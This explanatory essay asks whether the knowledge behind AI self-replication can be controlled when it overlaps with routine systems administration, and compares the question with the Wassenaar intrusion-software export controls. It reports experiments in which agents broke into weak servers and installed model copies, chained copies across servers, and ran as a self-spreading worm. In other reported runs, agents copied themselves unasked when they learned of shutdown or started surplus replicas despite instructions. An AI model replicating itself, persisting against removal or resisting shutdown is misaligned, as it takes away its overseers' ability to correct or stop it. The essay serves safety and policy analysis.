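# Can the knowledge behind AI self-replication be controlled when it is ordinary systems administration?

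## What replication-enabling knowledge is and what it would mean to control it

Autonomous replication means that an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without a person carrying out the steps. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it issue commands to a computer. Replication-enabling knowledge is the facts and skills an agent needs to do this, and most of it is systems administration: logging in to remote machines, moving large files, installing programs and keeping them running. Several AI companies and research institutes treat autonomous replication as a warning sign that people could lose control of AI systems. Any attempt to prevent replication by controlling this knowledge has to account for the many people who use it at work every day.

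### Copying a model to a rented server

Suppose an engineer at a small company wants to move a language model from an old server to a new one that the company rents by the hour. The model is Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. She logs in to the new machine over the internet and checks that it has enough graphics memory and disk space for the model. Then she copies the 119-gigabyte model across, installs and starts the program that runs it, and types in a test question. If the model answers, she installs the agent software too.

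An agent can do the same job. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to break into a computer and install a copy of a model on it. In a typical successful run, once the agent had a username and password for the target, it logged in, checked the graphics processors and the disk, copied the model over, installed the program to run it, started the program and sent a few test questions. Someone reading only the commands from the login onwards would struggle to tell this run from the engineer's work. The earlier step, in which the agent got the password out of a badly secured web application, does look like an attack. But an agent may not need to break in if the company has already given it a password for some other job.

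The most awkward case is probably a mixed one. The engineer tells an agent to set itself up on the new server, and it does. Since no person carried out the steps, this is autonomous replication by the definition above, which describes a technical event regardless of permission. It is also harmless, because she asked for it, the company pays for the machine, and she can switch it off.

### What a copy consists of

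The essential part of any copy of a model is its weights, a file of numbers acquired in training. Anyone with the file and large enough hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet.

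The difference matters for replication because an agent that depends on a model at OpenAI can copy its software to a new machine, but the copy still sends every request to OpenAI. If OpenAI turns that model off, the original and the copy both stop. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with openly available models for this reason in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*.

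Weights do nothing by themselves. An inference server is a program that loads them into the memory of the graphics processors, waits for requests and computes the answers. Air and colleagues' agents installed one named vLLM. Engineers also use "server" to mean the machine that the program runs on.

An inference server outputs only text. To act on a computer, the model needs an agent harness, a program that extracts a command from the model's text, runs it, returns the result to the model and repeats until the task is finished. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines the harness as everything in the agent that is fixed code or fixed text rather than model output, including the standing instructions that open every request to the model. Many harnesses can pause for a person to approve a command before running it, but Air and colleagues switched that approval off. For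 the open-weight models, they used general-purpose coding harnesses that anyone can download and that have no special provision for replication.

A full copy consists of a set of weights, an inference server, a harness and whatever instructions the agent was working from. Getting all this onto another machine requires remote login, which lets a person or program at one computer run commands on another, usually through SSH ("secure shell"). It also requires a credential, which can be a password or a secret file that serves as a key. A credential proves only that whoever presents it has it, so an engineer, a colleague who borrowed her password and an agent that found it in a database all get in the same way.

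Engineers rarely type these commands one at a time. They write a script, a list of commands that the computer runs by itself, and use it on one server or on five hundred. This is called automated deployment, and the field built around it is called DevOps, from "development" and "operations". Some companies have scripts that start another copy of a model whenever customer traffic rises and shut it down at night, without anyone stepping in. This differs from autonomous replication because a person worked out the steps beforehand and the model had no part in it, but the difference is not visible on the machine where the new copy appears.

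### Why copies are hard to stop

Pan and colleagues define self-replication more strictly than everyday usage does. The copy has to be running and able to take instructions, so a file on a disk does not count. It has to do everything the original does, including make further copies. It also has to be separate, so that it keeps running if somebody shuts the original down. The worry is that such copies would be hard to stop. A company whose AI service misbehaves can normally turn off the servers or suspend the customer's account, but when there are many separate copies and each can make more, shutting down one machine removes only one of them.

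The owner of one of those machines may not know that a model is running on it, and the model's developer has no way to find out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, contrasts this with the largest models, which have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. No company controls where a small open-weight model runs. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, wrote that for a replicator running on cheap household devices, "there's no centralized point to shut off". They also expected its numbers to double over days, which would be slow enough to leave defenders some time.

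*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A few stray copies on forgotten servers would fall well short of that. Replication is better thought of as one of the abilities that would make loss of control possible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it, along with resistance to shutdown, among the "precursor capabilities" for researchers to track.

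How worried we should be depends partly on who starts the copying. Air and colleagues distinguish people who deliberately release a self-copying agent, much as criminals already release self-spreading malware, from an agent that copies itself on its own initiative. The experiments so far provide much more evidence about whether agents can replicate than about whether they would do it unasked, because in most of them the researchers told the agent to replicate. Nolan quotes one sceptic, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, who objected that Anthropic's programs had explicit orders to spread and that the target machines needed no password. This is a fair objection to claims that agents are about to replicate on their own. It is less relevant to concerns about people with bad intentions, who would give exactly those orders.

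### Knowledge, tools and acts

Replication-enabling knowledge is highly dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. To replicate, an agent has to know how to resume a transfer that broke off at 80 gigabytes, how to tell whether a model will fit in a graphics processor's memory, and how to keep a program running after logging out. Manuals explain all of this, as do many forum posts by people who ran into the same problems. None of these sources mentions an AI copying itself, because until recently the people writing them didn't have that in mind.

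Calls to "control self-replication" can have three different targets. The first is this knowledge, whether it is in a manual or in the weights of a model trained on the manual. The second is the tools, such as the file-transfer program, the inference server, the harness, or a ready-made kit that bundles them and installs them on a list of machines. The kit is much easier to pick out than the file-transfer program, though a company with five hundred servers might well have built one for itself. The third is the act, such as logging in to a machine without its owner's permission or starting a copy that nobody asked for. Many countries already forbid unauthorised logins, regardless of what the intruder knows or what software they use.

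The means of control also differ in what they can reach. A developer can filter what a model learns, either by leaving certain documents out of its training text or by training the finished model further until it loses a skill. Filtering controls only knowledge. A developer can also have the model refuse certain requests, or restrict them to customers whose identity and business it has checked. These requests may ask the model to explain how to move a model to another server or to carry out the move, and a developer may want to treat the two differently. Finally, a government can pass laws that forbid an act, require a licence for a tool, or oblige a developer to filter training or restrict requests. Laws apply only to people and companies, so they cannot deter an agent running on a server that nobody knows about.

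A person who wants to release a self-copying agent can start from an open-weight model, train away its refusals (which Air and colleagues regard as a standing weakness of such models) and add whatever knowledge a filter had removed to the instructions. An agent acting on its own initiative has no such help, so missing knowledge might delay it for longer, at least until it found the information online.

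### Catching too much and catching too little

A rule can catch what it should leave alone, which is over-capture, or miss what it should catch, which is under-capture, and it can easily do both. For example, a simple rule might forbid an AI model from ever helping to copy a model's weights from one machine to another. That rule would deny help to the engineer at the start of this section and to every university lab that moves a model to a larger computer. Yet, read literally, it would not cover what the agent did in some of Air and colleagues' runs. The agent noticed that the same model was available on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and had the target machine download it from there instead of copying the weights from its own machine.

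The drafter could narrow the rule to forbid only helping an agent copy *its own* weights without permission. That would allow the engineer's work, but it would not cover what happened when Air and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not release. The agent installed Qwen's weights on the target instead of its own. The narrower rule also depends on whether the copying is permitted, which the model often cannot check because it has only the user's word.

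Over-capture matters especially because legitimate work is far more common than unauthorised replication. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers and inference servers are routine wherever people work with machine learning. Suppose that an AI model helps to install another model on a remote server in a million sessions, and that ten of these are unauthorised replication. Even a very good detector, one that flags 99 per cent of the bad sessions and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the good ones, would flag about ten bad sessions and ten thousand legitimate ones, or roughly a thousand false alarms for each real case. These numbers are invented, and the true proportion could be better or worse.

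Loosening the detector refuses fewer engineers but lets more of the ten through. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. A wrongly refused engineer loses an hour or switches to a competitor's model, while a missed replication might do no harm or might be very hard to undo. A filter, a refusal policy and a statute will each strike that balance differently, and none is worth much if its supporters consider only one kind of error.

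### Two earlier attempts to draw such a line

Anyone regulating replication-enabling knowledge would have to define the dangerous part of a useful practice, a task officials have faced before in cybersecurity and the life sciences. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added controls relating to "intrusion software", roughly, software that gets past a computer's defences. Security firms use the same techniques to find weaknesses in their clients' systems before criminals do. In the life sciences, the US government wrote policies on "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results somebody could directly misuse to do serious harm. Scientists also learn how to treat and prevent disease through much of that research. In both cases officials had to write a definition that an exporter or a laboratory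 could apply, and the people who did the useful work then had to comply with it.

The comparison is imperfect, mostly in ways that make control look harder. Exporters and laboratories are people and institutions that can apply for permission and wait for an answer. There are also fairly few of them, since not many firms write software to defeat a computer's defences and fewer handle dangerous pathogens. By contrast, almost any firm that runs its own servers has someone who copies large files to them and starts programs there.

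## The steps of replication and the everyday work each one resembles

To set up a working copy of itself, an agent has to get a machine, gain access to it, find its own weights and move them there, install the serving software and start the copy. Something also has to keep the copy running if it is to last. Developers have tested their models on much the same steps for some years. Pan and colleagues compared the replication tests of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All three included starting a computer, transferring an openly available model to it, installing the missing software and running the model as a service. These are all ordinary tasks for a system administrator.

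The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides the job a little differently. According to Air and colleagues, its four parts are obtaining resources, getting the weights out of wherever they are, deploying them on a computer, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the institute's 20 kinds of task. But the institute scored the tasks separately and never had a model do all of them in one run.

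### Six steps and their counterparts

| Step | Everyday counterpart | What sets the harmful case apart |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a machine | Provisioning: renting a server, or requesting one from the company's cloud account | Who pays, and whether the owner knows what the machine is for |
| Getting access | Remote login with a password or key | Whether the owner permitted the login. Breaking in is a distinct technique, though security testers use it too |
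| Finding and moving the weights | Backup, or migration to a new server | Whether the holder of the weights allows copying. For open-weight models, usually nothing |
| Installing the serving software | Deployment | Nothing |
| Starting the copy | Launching a service and sending it test requests | Whether anybody asked for the copy, and what instructions it runs on |
| Keeping it running | Monitoring and automatic restart | Whether the copy hides from the machine's owner or comes back after the owner removes it |

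Breaking in is the only technique in the table that an ordinary administrator has no use for. The harmful use of every other technique differs from the ordinary use in who permitted it, who pays for it and who can stop it, and little of that is visible in the commands.

An agent with a working payment card may not have to break into a machine, because it can rent one and looks like any other customer to the rental company. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100 graphics processors, enough to run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, at five to eight dollars an hour. A single A100, enough for the smaller Qwen models they tested, costs one or two dollars an hour.

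Moving the weights mostly takes patience. A transfer of 119 gigabytes can outlast the time limit on the command that started it, or fill the disk just before it finishes. Air and colleagues' agents transferred the files in four standard ways, so no single transfer method identifies a replication.

Installation tends to fail for reasons familiar to anyone who has taken over an old server. Pan and colleagues deliberately left some necessary packages off the installation list, so their agents had to work out what was missing. In a harder version of the test, some runs succeeded even though the target machine had incomplete software tools, restricted network access or too little disk space.

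Checking that the copy works is also routine. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), a paper on companies that run models for their own agents, recommends having real agents solve real tasks on a platform before anyone relies on it. Air and colleagues gave some of their agents nearly the same instruction, which was to copy the harness to the target, connect it to the newly installed model and try it on a small coding task.

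The last step resembles setting a service to restart after a crash or a power cut, which administrators do routinely. The same setting would bring an unwanted copy back after its host rebooted. Few of the experiments measure this step because most stop once the copy gives its first answer.

### Breaking in and copying in a single run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, tested the break-in and the copying together. Each run used two containers, which are compartments on one server that behave like separate computers. One held the agent and a set of weights. The other ran a small web application with one planted weakness that could be exploited to get a username and password for the machine. A prompt told the agent to take over this second machine and install a working copy of the model on it, and nobody intervened once the run had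 begun. Some versions of the prompt presented the job as a hacking contest and others as an authorised security test.

The researchers tracked eight milestones. Four belong to the break-in: finding the web application, extracting the username and password, logging in, and confirming full control of the machine ("root" access). The other four belong to the copying: finding the weights on the agent's own machine, getting them onto the target, starting the inference server, and getting an answer from the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered. Only the first two break-in milestones call for hacking. The other two, logging in with a valid password and checking one's permissions, are routine work for an administrator.

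The table below shows how many runs reached the most informative milestones against the first target application, excluding runs where the model refused the task. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B because they had no access to their own weights, while each Qwen model copied itself.

| Model | Runs | Full control of target | Weights on target | Server started | Copy answered | Success rate |
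|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13% |
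| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 | 33% |

### Where the runs failed

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 runs. It found the weights in 35 runs but got them onto the target in only 8, and just 2 ended with a working copy that answered. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took full control in 35 of 36 runs, one fewer than Opus 4, but 29 of its runs ended with a working copy.

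The success rate is the share of runs that gained full control multiplied by the share of those runs that went on to produce a working copy. This is 1.00 × 0.06 = 0.06 for Opus 4 and 0.97 × 0.83 = 0.81 for Opus 4.6, so the whole rise from 6 to 81 per cent came from the second factor, the copying and serving. Each model had only 36 runs, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 2 to 18 per cent for Opus 4 and 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

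OpenAI's models followed the same pattern. GPT-5 gained full control in 96 per cent of its runs but never got the inference server started. GPT-5.4 gained control in 94 per cent of its runs and produced a working copy in about a third of the runs where it did so.

The models also failed at later steps as they improved. Opus 4 mostly failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but then stalled at the last step, where 26 runs had a server running but only 6 had a copy that answered. Engineers are familiar with this kind of failure, for example when the program is running but the model behind it is still loading or has run out of memory.

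The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B had the same success rate as GPT-5.4, 33 per cent, but its failures were split differently between breaking in and copying. It gained control in only 58 per cent of its runs and made working copies in 57 per cent of those, so the two steps were about equally hard for it. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, also open-weight, gained control in 30 of its 47 runs, but 15 of those then failed at a step that existed only because of the experiment's design. The researchers had one agent break in and then start another to do the copying, and in those 15 runs the second agent never started. A different harness might have avoided many of these failures.

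The milestone counts don't establish that the older models knew too little systems administration, or that withholding such knowledge would keep newer ones from replicating. Opus 4 very probably knew how to copy a file between two machines, because any introduction to the subject explains it. It may have lacked the ability to see a long transfer through, notice that it had stalled and try something else. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures in the two-agent runs to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. They explicitly distinguish these causes from a lack of capability. If they are right, at least part of the bottleneck was keeping a long task going and managing time and context, which no filter on documents about servers would fix.

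The agents in this experiment could get into the target only by hacking it, so a model with no hacking skill would have failed every run. But a test of hacking skill would have been a poor guide to the danger of replication. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 took over the target equally often, while the rate at which they produced working copies differed more than tenfold, so a developer that tracked only hacking scores would have missed the change.

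The skills that improved are also ones that developers want to improve. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark, scores agents on engineering work for the programs that serve models to customers, and it tested several Claude and GPT-5.6 configurations. If a developer deliberately made a model worse at installing and repairing inference servers, the model would probably do badly on this benchmark, and some paying customers would notice.

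### Easy targets and harder ones

Air and colleagues made the break-in easy, which limits how much weight to put on the finding that ordinary administration was the bottleneck. Each application had one common, simple weakness. The target had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated requests and no software to detect intruders. Finding the weakness led straight to a password for the whole machine, which the researchers concede real web applications rarely expose in this way. The prompt named the target, which already had graphics processors large enough to run the model. An agent loose on the internet would have to find such a machine itself, and Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

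The runs with Opus 4.6, a commercial model, show that it can break into a weak server and install somebody else's model there. They did not test whether it could get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems, which are presumably better defended than a purpose-built practice target.

Air and colleagues also let copies attack further machines. They rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first and left it alone. The agent broke into the second server, installed itself and passed the prompt on to the copy, which did the same to the third, and so on to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each server had a different weakness. However, the researchers had prepared the route by arranging for the next target to appear under the same name at every stage. The completed chain shows that this can happen, but is much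 weaker evidence of how often it would. If each hop succeeded a third of the time, as in the single-hop runs, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the researchers restarted the experiment from copies that earlier runs had produced, and 9 per cent of attempts succeeded at the second hop and 6 per cent at the third.

Outside specialists were interested but not alarmed. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Page quotes one who considers self-replication less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen passwords and other everyday attacks.

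Hacking is harder when the targets are more realistic. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six AI systems on simulated networks meant to resemble real ones. The best of them, GPT-5.5, solved 16.1 per cent of the tasks that involved breaking in through a web application and 31.7 per cent of the tasks that came after a break-in, such as moving further into the network. More concrete hints raised these scores to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent. GPT-5.4, an older model, had taken over Air and colleagues' target in 94 per cent of its runs, and most of that difference is clearly due to the targets. These figures date from June 2026 and newer models have probably improved on them, but against realistic defences the break-in may well be the bottleneck after all.

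*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a worm, which is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by copying itself. The researchers built it around an open-weight model from 2025 that is small enough to fit on a single graphics processor. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, each with at least one known type of weakness. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Only 44 per cent of individual attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded, usually because the model chose the right approach but wrote faulty attack code. Once the worm controlled a machine, it replicated there in 88 per cent of cases.

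So in this experiment the hacking was the weaker half, but the model needed help to reach the 88 per cent. On its own, the small model kept making errors when setting up the software that the copy needed, especially on sparsely equipped machines. Guan and colleagues therefore wrote a set of tools, reused for every later copy, that packaged the worm's code, installed its dependencies and launched it. The model dealt with whatever the tools couldn't handle, such as a refused permission or a missing library. The researchers describe this phase as a shift from "offensive exploitation to software deployment", and the tools do the job of the deployment scripts that a DevOps team writes for its own servers.

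Most of the replications behind the 88 per cent figure moved only the worm's code, because the researchers saved on hardware by having all the copies in the main runs draw on a shared pool of running models. In a separate test the worm had to install a working inference server as well, and it succeeded in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. The network was also easy to spread through, since every machine could reach every other and none ran software to detect attacks.

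Outside information also helped the worm break into machines. While the worm ran, the harness gave it public descriptions of weaknesses that researchers had published only after the model's training ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three extra machines with those weaknesses.

The two experiments had different results on whether breaking in or installation is harder because each made a different step easy. Air and colleagues used weak targets and general-purpose harnesses, so strong models got in almost every time and then struggled with the installation. Guan and colleagues used a weaker model on a more varied network and automated the installation. The finding that ordinary administration was the bottleneck therefore applies to capable models attacking weak targets without the help of purpose-built tools, not to all replication.

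### Copies made without breaking in

A control on hacking would not stop an agent that can replicate without hacking. Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested such a case in early 2025. They gave each agent an ID and a secret key for an authorisation service, modelled on the one that Google's cloud customers use. When the agent presented them correctly, the service started a new machine and gave the agent access. The agent then had to transfer its files, install and start the model, and start the agent program. Its task was to produce a running replica, and the prompt contained no procedure for doing so. The paper includes a five-stage procedure for its readers, which could pass for an installation guide apart from its purpose.

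Of the 32 models tested, 11 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best two, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded in seven. Even a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in some runs. All of these models are now old, and far better ones are available.

Across the 32 models, the correlation between a model's success rate and its average score on LiveBench, a broad public test of ability, was 0.69. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose in perfect step, and 0 that they had no linear relation.) Among individual abilities, language and coding were the most closely correlated with success, at 0.71 and 0.70. These figures are rough because there were so few models, and they don't show which abilities caused the success. But they fit the idea that replication draws on the same competence as other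 command-line work. If so, there may be no separate body of replication knowledge to remove.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the research, calls the Fudan result only "weakly plausible" evidence that current systems can replicate autonomously. It interprets the UK AI Security Institute's separate tasks as evidence to the contrary and rates the overall case as speculative. Its main objection is that neither study put an agent through a realistic series of obstacles, including acquiring resources and evading detection. This is a reasonable objection to any claim that agents could survive in the wild, but it matters less for an agent that already has a password and a machine, which is roughly the position of an agent that a company uses to run its servers.

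Anthropic's experiments of October 2026 also made access easier than usual. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests in which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Administration therefore made up a larger share of the remaining work.

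In the main runs of these studies, the researchers told the agent to copy itself or to spread. Pan and colleagues also report successful runs in which an agent working on an unrelated task noticed that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without explicit instruction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, never told agents to replicate. They put each agent in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by software that starts and stops copies of programs on request. The agent was itself part of the service. As requests piled up and response times grew, it had to bring the load back to a healthy level. The researchers expected it to add copies, and three in total were enough. They counted how often agents went beyond what the task required.

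Fourteen of the 21 model configurations overshot in at least one of ten trials, and six did so in more than half. Qwen2.5-72B overshot every time, creating an average of 6.6 new copies per trial, while Claude Sonnet 4 always added exactly two and never overshot. Both solved the task in all ten trials, so a test that measured only success would have rated them equal. Reasoning before acting seemed to help. Qwen3-32B overshot in 80 per cent of trials with reasoning on and in all of them with it off, though with only ten trials per setting, the difference could easily be due to chance.

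In another scenario, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been restrained before, started too many copies in 90 per cent of trials, while Qwen2.5-72B never did. Zhang and colleagues interpret such changes as a response to a threat to the agent's survival. The instructions may also explain them, because they made continuous availability the agent's primary mission. A human operator with the same orders might have started too many copies as well. The scenario shows that agents can multiply without being explicitly asked to, but it is weaker evidence that they do so to preserve themselves.

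When an open-weight model added an instance, the new instance had its own weights, but the commercial models copied only the agent's code and configuration, so their copies still depended on the developer. Zhang and colleagues count both as replication, arguing that ten surplus agents can disrupt a cluster wherever their model runs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the same two scenarios. It emphasizes the risk from agents that disregard resource limits or instructions not to proliferate.

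Every agent had permission to log in and add copies, and it did so with a standard command that Kubernetes operators use all the time. The technique was the same for the third copy, which the service needed, and the tenth, which it didn't. This makes it difficult to write a rule against the excess copies, because one would have to know how many the task required.

Zhang and colleagues tried telling the agents not to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then added copies in 20 per cent of trials, down from 90, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped altogether. The rate for Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned off only fell from 100 to 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still adding copies in every trial.

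## How export controls defined intrusion software, and what went wrong

The techniques behind spyware have legitimate uses, as does the command that made the surplus copies in Zhang and colleagues' cluster. Engineers use some of these techniques to repair a server without switching it off. Governments had to deal with this overlap in 2013, when they tried to restrict the trade in spyware.

The governments worked through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and now has 42 member states. The United States, Russia, India and nearly all EU countries belong to it, but China and Israel do not. Members change its control lists by consensus at a meeting each December, then write the changes into their own laws. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that a company can still send a listed item abroad if it first gets a government licence. *Regulating Commercial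 Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) points out that the lists cover only transfers, so they do not limit making, owning or using a listed item at home.

The 2013 additions were a response to findings during the Arab Spring, when journalists and researchers learned that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that used them against their critics. Korzak names Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team among the sellers. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) describes a case in which the Ethiopian government used Gamma's technology against a citizen in Maryland. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, discovered this before the US government did. France and Britain had been criticised for allowing such exports, and each proposed an addition to the dual-use list. The members adopted both additions in December 2013.

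One addition covered equipment that monitors traffic across a whole telecommunications network. It applied only to products that performed every function on a list, and few people objected to it. The other covered intrusion software, and lawyers, officials and programmers argued about it for most of a decade.

### A definition in two tiers

Under the 2013 text, a program is intrusion software if it meets an opening condition and also does at least one of two things. The opening condition is that somebody has "specially designed or modified" the program to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". A note gives examples of these countermeasures. One is address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where the parts of a program sit in memory so that an attacker cannot easily find them. Another is sandboxing, which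 limits what a program can reach on the machine. The program must then do one of the following:

- (a) extract data from the device, or modify data on it;
- (b) modify the "standard execution path" of another program so that it runs instructions from outside.

The text exempts several kinds of product by name, including copy-protection software, software that owners install to track lost or stolen equipment, and debuggers, which programmers use to find faults.

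The members then required licences for two groups of items related to intrusion software, but not for intrusion software itself. The first group is systems and software specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. The second is "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law, technology means information, such as technical data or instruction, so this entry was an attempt to control knowledge.

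FinFisher, a spyware product that Gamma sold to police and intelligence agencies, shows how the two tiers were supposed to work. The program installed on the target's computer is intrusion software, and sending a copy abroad needs no licence. Exporting the software that the agency uses to build, install and control that program does need one. According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, the negotiators chose this arrangement because antivirus companies and researchers constantly send each other samples of malicious software, and requiring licences for the samples would have delayed these exchanges.

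### Ordinary software under the definition

A function-based definition describes what a tool does technically, so officials don't have to find out what the buyer wants it for. But it works only if harmful tools do something that harmless ones don't. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that the definition of intrusion software didn't meet this condition.

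Their best-known example is Detours, a Microsoft library that rewrites parts of a program in memory so that a call to one function runs the user's own code instead. Programmers call this hooking. They use it to fix security holes in running software, monitor programs and find faults, and malware writers use it too. Detours exists to modify the execution path, so it meets (b). Bratus and colleagues put its tools for managing and automating the modifications in the tier that needs a licence.

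Bratus and colleagues write that Detours fits the definition "squarely", which goes a little too far. Meeting (b) is not enough, because the program must also be designed to avoid detection or defeat a countermeasure, and Microsoft did not obviously design Detours for either. They answer that nobody knows what "defeat" means. For example, when engineers patch a server that must stay running, the patching program searches the memory for the pieces that address randomisation has shuffled, and so recovers what the countermeasure was meant to hide. Bratus and colleagues think a reasonable judge would call that defeating it, and an exporter would find little in the text to support a different reading.

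Antivirus software has a similar problem. Hinck reports that the security companies Symantec and FireEye complained that the definition covered their products because antivirus software hooks into other programs to inspect them. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering how Windows ran, at a time when Microsoft offered nothing comparable.

Remote management is the closest of these cases to the work in the previous section. A remote-management program reads data from a distant computer, changes its settings and makes it run commands sent from elsewhere. It plainly meets (a) and perhaps (b), so only the opening condition excludes it from the definition. Once a vendor makes the program hard for a thief to notice or remove, that condition may no longer exclude it. The exception for tracking lost equipment suggests that the negotiators had noticed this problem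 for at least one kind of product.

Such exceptions did not reassure Bratus and colleagues, because the exceptions name finished products, while programmers build and share components. For example, a debugger contains a module that interrupts a program and diverts it. If a researcher releases an improved version of that module without the debugger's user interface, it may no longer count as a debugger. They saw the same problem in the line between the two tiers. Programmers routinely write tools to generate code they once wrote by hand, and under the 2013 text that step could turn an item that needed no licence into one that did.

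### The developer's intent

Bratus (2015) made a more basic objection in a short note, *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*. The drafters had wanted to describe a technical capability without judging anyone's intentions, but Bratus argued that they failed because the phrase "standard execution path" depends on an intention they never mentioned.

To decide whether a tool has modified a program's standard path, an official first has to know what the standard path is. A program contains many paths, some of which it rarely takes, and nothing in the code marks any of them as standard. The official can't rely on how often a path is taken, because programs also have to handle rare conditions correctly and they keep old, largely forgotten features. Bratus cites the Shellshock flaw as an example of a feature that attackers exploited long after its introduction, when the developers could say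 that they had never meant it to work that way.

The remaining candidate is the specification, meaning what the developers intended the program to do. There is no general way to work that out from the code. Bratus points out that if there were, finding security flaws would be simple and nobody would need the export control. The definition therefore amounts to software that makes a program do something its programmers did not intend. Most emergency patches do that too, because they add outside instructions that the original program was not designed to accept.

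This argument about (b) is convincing, but it does not refute the whole definition. A program can also qualify under (a) by extracting data, and whether data left a machine is a question of fact. The opening condition refers to purpose explicitly, in the words "specially designed". Bratus replies that this condition narrows the definition very little, because neither attackers nor defenders use techniques that cannot get past modern countermeasures. Defenders also have to break through protections that criminals set up, as when ransomware resists removal.

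A rule that depends on intent can still work, because courts infer people's intentions all the time. But this rule depended on the intent of the software's original programmer, which reveals almost nothing about whether the buyer of a hacking tool plans to spy on journalists. A purpose-based definition, which depends on why somebody made or obtained a tool, would at least have covered the intent of the seller or the buyer.

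### "Exploits were never the target"

Supporters of the control thought the critics had misread it. Privacy International, which had campaigned for limits on surveillance exports, put the researchers' worries to officials who had helped draft the text. The officials said they had never meant to restrict legitimate security research. By their account, an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to get into a system, would need no licence, and neither would vulnerability reports or the software people use to remove the manufacturer's restrictions from their own iPhones. Public-domain software and basic scientific research had standing exemptions. Experts from the negotiations said much the same to writers at Just Security, a website on national-security law, and gave FinFisher as an example of what they meant to control.

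The text supports this reply for the code of an exploit, because an exploit is at most intrusion software, which needs no licence. The reply is much weaker for knowledge. A researcher who sends a colleague abroad an unpublished account of how to get past a phone's defences is sending technology for the development of intrusion software. The 2013 text required a licence for that, and it did not distinguish her from a spyware company briefing its engineers.

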